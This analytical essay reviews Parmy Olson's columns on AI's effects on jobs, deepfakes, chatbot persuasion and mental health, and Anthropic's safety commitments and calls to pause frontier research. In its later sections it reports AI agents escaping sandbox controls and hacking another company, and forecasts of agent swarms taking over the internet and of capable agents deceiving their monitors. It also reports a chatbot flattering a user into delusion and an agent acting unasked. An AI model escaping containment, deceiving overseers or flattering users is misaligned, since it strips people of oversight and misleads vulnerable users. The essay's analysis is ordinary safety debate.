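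Olson's main source is *We Are Not Machines*, a book by the Financial Times journalist Sarah O'Connor. O'Connor profiles television subtitle translators who now correct AI output, truck drivers who oversee self-driving trucks, and Amazon warehouse workers. The Amazon workers used to walk around to find products. Now they stand still while robots bring products to them, and they follow a system's instructions about which shelf or box to use. The new work takes less effort, but it is more intense, lonelier and less creative. Olson adds Zeb Evans, head of the software company ClickUp, who cut nearly a quarter of his staff and wants those who remain to manage thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and review their output.

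O'Connor compares this with the methods of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who broke factory work into tiny, standard tasks in the early twentieth century. Output rose and owners grew richer, but workers lost the chance to use their own judgement, and many went on strike. Her counterexample is Buurtzorg, a Dutch nonprofit that organises home nurses into teams of about a dozen with almost no middle managers. Its nurses decide how long to spend with each patient, taking account of what the patient's family and friends can do, whereas in a more rigid system managers might set the time. Costs fell, and patients and staff were happier.

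This worry is more interesting than mass unemployment, and it could come true even if the employment figures don't change. But Olson supports it only with profiles and one chief executive's plan, the kind of testimony she criticised Shumer for in February. She admits that job quality is harder to measure. Surveys that asked people in the same occupations about their work before and after AI arrived would help, but she cites none.

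Buurtzorg shows that an employer can save money by trusting its staff, but employers who bring in AI may not follow its example, since home nursing is hard to automate and Buurtzorg has no shareholders to satisfy. Olson asks companies to think harder about which tasks they hand over. The history she recounts suggests that this may not be enough, because the factory workers who disliked Taylor's system did not wait for employers to reconsider. In *The real risk of AI* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), O'Connor is more hopeful than the comparison with Taylor might suggest, and explains why people still have control over how automation will shape their lives.

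### Why the forecasts softened

Olson also noticed that the chief executives had become more cheerful. In May, Amodei told Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time. Altman said the same month that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. Both were preparing to list their companies on the stock market at valuations of around $1 trillion each. Olson suggests that threats of job loss had appealed to businesses hoping to cut their wage bills. A listing, however, has to appeal to ordinary investors, who had become more sceptical of AI, and to pension funds worried about regulation.

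Olson makes Amodei's retreat look larger than it was. In April she wrote that he had warned AI "could" wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but in June she wrote that he had warned it "would" eliminate more than half. His new position is also conditional. If AI does 90% of a job, one worker can handle the human part of ten such jobs, so employment holds steady only if customers want ten times as much of the product. Demand for software might grow that much, but it is hard to imagine the same for audits.

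The suspicion about timing is reasonable, but there are other explanations. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better* (Angelo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane was already asking the industry in April to tone down its rhetoric, after personal attacks on AI leaders. Outlook Business' *Are Silicon Valley Techbros Overhyping the AI Job Threat?* reports that Amodei's comments on disruption instead became more frequent as Anthropic's listing approached. Perhaps Altman looked at the employment figures and changed his mind, as Olson had been asking people to do since February.

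If frightening and reassuring forecasts are both treated as marketing, only to different audiences, then no forecast could count against the theory. Internal documents or testimony about why the executives changed their message would test the theory better than the dates do.

### The labour market after June

According to ThePrint's *Why AI hasn’t triggered the predicted white-collar layoffs*, unemployment in advanced economies was still near record lows by August 2026 and white-collar work had not shrunk as predicted, even though AI had spread through the economy faster than any earlier technology.

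Olson's own evidence from the autumn concerns how little people were using AI agents. In November, *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem* (Olson, 2026) reported that Australia's Commonwealth Bank had dropped a plan to cut 45 customer-service staff after its agents led to a surge in calls. The research firm Gartner found that fewer than 10% of the agents businesses had deployed brought a robust return. During Halloween week, customers used agents for only 504 of the 320 million trips that Uber and Uber Eats handled, or fewer than two in a million.

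The Uber figure is weak evidence about employment, since a person who orders dinner without an agent may still work for a company that has stopped hiring junior analysts. Olson also gives evidence that people are adopting agents. Meta's Muse agent reached 10 million users in the United States and Canada within about six weeks, although some ended up checking everything it did.

National statistics can also miss a collapse in one profession. If an occupation employs 1% of the workforce and loses a tenth of its jobs, unemployment rises by at most a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice. An essay in the London Review of Books in spring 2026 said of computer programming that "the technology works, and the jobs are disappearing". In Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, an interviewee named Kinder expected law, finance, consulting, sales and clerical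 work to be among the most exposed fields, based on data about which tasks people could do much faster with a chatbot. Those time savings are a reasonable guide to where job losses would begin, though they don't necessarily lead to job losses.

Olson was right that there was no general collapse in professional employment, at least up to August. But Amodei's forecast runs to about 2030, and AI improved a great deal during 2026. Companies take time to reorganise around a new technology, a lesson Olson herself drew from the internet.

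### Deepfakes, propaganda and chatbots

Olson has also written about near-term harms that AI companies are less keen to advertise, and for these she usually proposes a remedy. In January 2024 she criticised Facebook for removing fake videos but only labelling fake audio. Her best example, in Butler Eagle's *Facebook’s tolerance for audio deepfakes is absurd*, is a forged recording of a Slovak party leader discussing how to buy votes. It spread days before he lost the September 2023 election, while the country's media were observing a 48-hour blackout, so nobody was around to debunk it. She says it is impossible to know whether the recording swayed anyone.

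Olson wanted Facebook to remove deceptive audio. That is better than a label people may ignore, but it wouldn't fix the problem she describes, because someone must first establish that a recording is fake. There was no reliable tool for detecting fake audio, and Full Fact, a British charity with 13 fact-checkers, needed two days to check one clip of the Labour leader Keir Starmer.

She took a harder line in January 2026, after users of X asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to undress women in thousands of photographs. *Elon Musk AI's Fake Nudes Are a Provocation Too Far* (Olson, 2026) describes a woman who posted a picture of herself in a red dress with her cat and within hours found fake nudes of herself across the site. The Week's *Will regulators put a stop to Grok's deepfake porn images* quotes Olson's call for European and British regulators to ban the site. She acknowledged that no Western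 democracy had ever blocked an American social network.

The best experimental evidence in any of these columns is about political persuasion. The Star's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025) describes an experiment with almost 80,000 people and 19 language models, run by a team from Oxford and the London School of Economics. The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to use lots of facts, and they made about 25 claims in a ten-minute conversation. One model's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% under that instruction. The change in people's views was still present a month later. A 200-word written statement had much less effect. The researchers had paid people to take part, though, and Olson thought a campaign could build such a bot for about $50,000 but might struggle to get voters to talk to it.

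Her columns on mental health rely more on individual cases, as she acknowledges. In April 2025 she wrote in TechCentral that most of the teenagers she had interviewed about Character.ai, an app for talking to invented characters, used it for several hours a day, and one for as many as seven. She also cited 2022 research that found lonely people formed the strongest attachments to AI, so heavy use may be partly a symptom of loneliness rather than its cause. She took her remedy from Tomasz Hollanek, a technology ethicist at Cambridge, who wants designers to add "friction", such as pauses and requests for consent. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulation that could cause clear harm, but she thought it did not address the slower influence of a chatbot designed to be someone's best friend.

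That July, she reported in the Taipei Times (2025) that the lawyer Meetali Jain had heard in one month from more than a dozen people who had suffered a psychotic break or delusions after using chatbots. Jain also represents the family of a 14-year-old boy in a lawsuit alleging that a Character.ai chatbot contributed to his suicide. To show how a chatbot can feed a delusion, Olson cited a transcript in which ChatGPT praised a user in ever grander terms, eventually calling the user a "demiurge", a creator of the universe. She credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with sharing the transcript, so one of the best-known members of the x-risk camp had also noticed a near-term harm.

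Jain proposed borrowing ideas from family law, arguing that users experience a real relationship even when they know the chatbot isn't a person. Olson supported protections of that kind and called for oversight of the companies. Later in 2025, in *Admit it, you're in a relationship with AI*, Olson suggested steps people could take without waiting for a law, such as setting ChatGPT to answer briefly and without flattery, and taking their problems to friends. This is good advice for people who already suspect that a chatbot has too much influence over them, but someone in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to change the settings.

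## Anthropic and the promise of safety

Anthropic is the hardest case for Olson's view of AI companies, because its founders left OpenAI over safety and still describe safety as the company's reason for existing. In February 2026 she presented that commitment as a commercial strength. By September she found the commitment increasingly hard to reconcile with building superintelligence, and she wanted Anthropic to stop its most advanced research.

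### The "cult of safety"

In *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, published in February, Olson asked how a company of roughly 2,000 people had launched more than 30 products and features in a month. OpenAI had about twice the staff and Microsoft more than a hundred times as many, yet neither had recently shipped anything with as much impact. Olson credited belief, writing that worry about existential risk had become "a kind of ideology" at Anthropic, with Amodei as its high priest. Twice a month he gathers the staff for a "Dario Vision Quest", a long talk about trustworthy AI, geopolitics and the labour market. Boris Cherny, a lead engineer, told Olson that anyone there, if asked privately, would say they had come to make AI safe.

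Olson thinks this belief helps Anthropic in two ways. People who share a mission work closely together, so Anthropic avoids the internal friction that slows down Google and Microsoft. Its attention to safety has also made its models among the most honest on the market. They invent fewer facts and admit ignorance more readily, which business customers like. Olson's evidence for their honesty is a ranking by researchers at Scale AI, who are unlikely to have favoured Anthropic because its competitor Meta has invested in Scale AI.

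The claim about friction is harder to establish. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind, told Olson that armies are said to fight better for a noble cause, but added that Anthropic had concentrated on one very good coding tool while OpenAI pursued several projects at once. That focus could explain much of Anthropic's success without any ideology. Olson's detail about recruitment is better evidence that the belief is at least sincere. When Meta tried to hire Anthropic's researchers in 2025, it assured them that it would move away from open-source AI, which the researchers considered dangerous. With its budget, Meta would have had little reason to do this if they cared only about money.

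This makes the marketing argument she returned to in April harder to apply to Anthropic. Its staff seem to believe in the danger, even if that belief also helps sell its products. But the column conflates two meanings of safety. Customers will pay for a model that admits it doesn't know the answer to a tax question, because it is a better product. That admission is little evidence of whether a far more capable model would accept being shut down, and few customers will pay extra to have that tested.

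Olson ended by wondering whether the culture would last. Anthropic was raising $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, and she expected increasing pressure to put growth ahead of safety, as had happened to the founders in *Supremacy*. By June, Fortune (2026) put the valuation at almost $1 trillion.

### How many people work on safety

In March, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) compared what the companies said about safety with how many people they employed to work on it. She wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and that spending on their jobs looked like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of the column, gives her estimate as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind,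 Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. That is about 3.4%. Mentat says her counting method is undisclosed.

The number of people working on safety at an AI company depends on what counts as safety. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, put the company's number at about 200, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. He included the teams that build guardrails, write the rules for how models should behave and carry out investigations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which counted technical safety researchers, gave OpenAI 15 and Google DeepMind 30. The broader count makes sense for someone worried about chatbots' effects on mental health, which Olson mentions at the start of her column, but the narrower one is probably closer to the number of people working out how to control a superintelligence.

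Even the broad count fits poorly with Cherny's statement that everyone at Anthropic was there for safety. If about 200 of the 373 people worked at OpenAI, the other three companies had about 170 between them. Even if all of those people worked at Anthropic, they would have made up less than a tenth of its staff. Cherny could still be right if his colleagues think that building the most advanced models is itself safety work because it keeps a careful company in front. Olson attacked that belief in September.

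Headcount is a crude measure because a company can raise its percentage of safety staff just by renaming jobs. The share of computing power that goes to safety experiments would be harder to fake.

*Anthropic’s Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy* (Olson, May 2026) turns to Anthropic's clients. It opens with a gathering at a mansion in Oxfordshire, where Amodei was due to meet 50 bosses from some of Europe's largest companies. He had shortened his European trip to a day or two, and Olson writes that he was so hard to pin down because of Mythos, the model Anthropic had held back from general release in April. Her February column described safety as winning clients' trust, while the May headline describes customers as uneasy. Both could be true, since a bank can believe that a supplier is honest about a dangerous product and still worry about who else will get hold of it.

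### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Anthropic was by then warning publicly about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Fortune reported in June that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic had urged an industry-wide pause. They wrote that Claude now produced more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The Internet Governance Project (IGP, 2026) replied that a moratorium would work only if every government and firm in the industry obeyed it, and that some did not want to.

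On 7 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. His post had 159 million views three days later, when Newton (2026) wrote about it in *The AI safety vibe shift*. Coxon said that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030, and that the two companies were "gambling with our lives".

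In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport was more shocked by the replies. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Calling that a threat is unfair, since Hubinger was describing a danger he wants to prevent. But anyone who gives those odds and keeps working at a frontier lab owes the public an explanation.

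Other reactions were divided. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. Marcus also rejected the forecast, but defended Coxon against false claims about his career, including that he had been an entry-level employee. Forlini (2026) objected in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had not told people what to do about the threat.

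Amodei (2026) answered within days in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He added that progress "will still seem fast". He said he had always wanted a middle way, because building AI too fast is reckless, while not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In television interviews on 13 September, he said he agreed with Coxon.

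### The September column

Olson (2026) replied the next day, in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, that slowing down was not enough. She found the essay vague and thought its most concrete proposal, that outside auditors should work inside Anthropic and its rivals, "simply kicks the can down the road". She wrote that if Amodei truly agreed with Coxon, he would halt his company's most advanced research, above all on agents that can independently create their own successors.

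Her main reason is that more powerful agents are more likely to deceive people and can be harder to monitor. Researchers working on RSI say they can contain it in a "sandbox", a computing environment closed off from the internet. But in July, OpenAI agents escaped their controls and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei himself wrote that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

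That last admission is her best argument against relying on auditors. They can confirm that a company ran its tests and restricted access to a model, but they can't vouch for the inner workings of a model that its own makers don't understand. But her remedy also needs auditors, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab has given up RSI or carried on in secret, and rivals are unlikely to stop without verification.

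She also says that, for competitive reasons, Anthropic and OpenAI have obscured details of how their models process information. If so, part of the monitoring problem results from a business decision, which the companies could reverse without halting AI development. Such secrecy also hinders outsiders more than the companies' own staff.

Olson says Amodei tends to exaggerate, citing his forecast about white-collar jobs, yet she also uses his forecast about the internet. That forecast would be weak evidence of the danger, but she is mostly accusing him of inconsistency, and that accusation only requires that he believe what he wrote.

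The accusation doesn't quite succeed. Suppose Amodei thought the chance of catastrophe was 10% with Anthropic among the leaders and 12% if it left the field to less careful companies. He could then carry on without contradicting himself, even though a 10% chance is terrible. Olson regards this reasoning as a Silicon Valley habit of treating superintelligence as inevitable and concluding that the "good guys" must get there first. The important question is whether Anthropic makes its rivals more careful or only makes them hurry. Her February column is some evidence that it makes them hurry, since it describes Anthropic as a small company whose products had put much larger ones under pressure.

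### The precedents: gene-splicing and uranium

Olson concedes that stopping sounds extreme but offers two precedents. In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary moratorium on certain gene-splicing experiments because they feared the hazards. More recently, the United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich uranium, which can fuel a power station or a bomb.

The biologists' moratorium was short. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on rules that let most of the work resume, including the use of sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. Most were academics, with no investors waiting for a product, and they had a fairly clear idea of what containment would involve. The nearest equivalent in AI is the sandbox, and the escape in July showed that it can fail. This strengthens the case for a pause but makes it much harder to say when the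 pause should end.

The Emirates are closer to what Olson has in mind for Anthropic, because they have nuclear power without the most dangerous step in making the fuel. But they agreed to forgo a capability they had never had, and the agreement brought them American nuclear cooperation. Anthropic would give up what it does best and get nothing in return. The example is a better argument for a deal between several parties than for one company stopping alone.

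### China, and the price of stopping

Amodei still opposed a pause in November. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

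The argument about China is weaker against Olson than it looks, because she asked Anthropic to stop, and if it did, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of their Chinese competitors. The argument is much stronger against a pause by every American lab. But if Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI and Google would carry on, so the danger might hardly change. Stopping would help mainly if others followed, or if it persuaded governments that the people closest to the technology meant what they said.

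Olson also thinks that stopping would cost Anthropic less than investors fear. She writes that many businesses prefer small, cheap models for specific tasks and can't work out how to use even basic AI. Much of AI's future value would come from using what companies built in the last two years. Anthropic could prosper in "the more boring role of IT provider".

In November Olson added some support for this. Gartner had found that agents work best on narrow jobs such as matching invoices with purchase orders, and she wanted technology companies to tell customers more about where agents are useful. But she also described a software engineer who stopped using Meta's agent after it messaged him about an email he had never asked it to find. Meta blamed a bug. Customers like him may want more reliable models, and the research she wants to halt could help make models more reliable.

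Her evidence on prices is also awkward for her argument. OpenAI cut the price of its small Luna model by 80% in July, which she takes as a sign that customers want cheaper models. The cut also shows the risk for any company that plans to rely on its existing models, since their price can collapse and customers can leave when a rival releases something better. If it did so, Anthropic would probably survive as a good business, but one worth much less than $1 trillion. For anyone who believes Hubinger's 10%, that loss is small compared with the danger, and Olson's case would have been stronger if she had said so. Altman gave something up, or found a convenient reason for doing so, when he agreed that AI should slow down and said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026.

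Selling only existing products raises a further difficulty, because Anthropic's best-known product writes software and AI research consists largely of writing software. Even if the company did no RSI research, its customers could use Claude to speed up their own.

### The steps of 30 November

Eleven weeks after Olson's column, Anthropic announced a small slowdown, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful.

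The 14-day wait is relevant to Olson's worry about RSI because it delays the use of a new model to help build the next one. The wait slows this cycle but doesn't stop it. If a company produced a new frontier model every three months, a two-week wait would lengthen the cycle by about 15%, or less if the company kept using older models for the research in the meantime.

The training delay may matter even less. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the six weeks, so Anthropic can then start training with better methods. Such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, but even a delay ten times as long would be only about a month.

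Amodei's proposals for legislation are closer to what Olson wanted. They include evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and a limit that *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises as "a speed limit to prevent full RSI". Amodei wants the law to impose on every company a version of what Olson wanted him to impose on Anthropic. This deals with the problem of rivals, but it means waiting for Congress, and the six to twelve months in his warning about the internet had started in September.

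Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In the essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, because he says the risk depends on its builders' choices. That is true, but those choices include whether to keep building AI.

### Olson and the x-risk camp

Lifland, like Olson, thinks Amodei has not gone far enough. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined effort to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in one country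 can't be enough.

Olson's demand is simpler and easier to carry out, since Amodei could act on it without anyone's permission. Its weakness is that it binds only one company. She dismissed his call for coordination between governments and industry as airy, but Lifland sees coordination as the main purpose of pausing. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence would also apply to everyone.

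Olson and many in the x-risk camp also disagree about how tempting superintelligence is. Olson thinks that most customers don't need it and that a company can do well without it. Many in the x-risk camp expect it to be immensely valuable and powerful, so they doubt that any company or country will hold off building it for long. If Olson is right, holding back should mean giving up fairly little, and a deal with China should be easier to reach. But a company that stopped would leave its competitors with more to gain if the x-risk camp is right.
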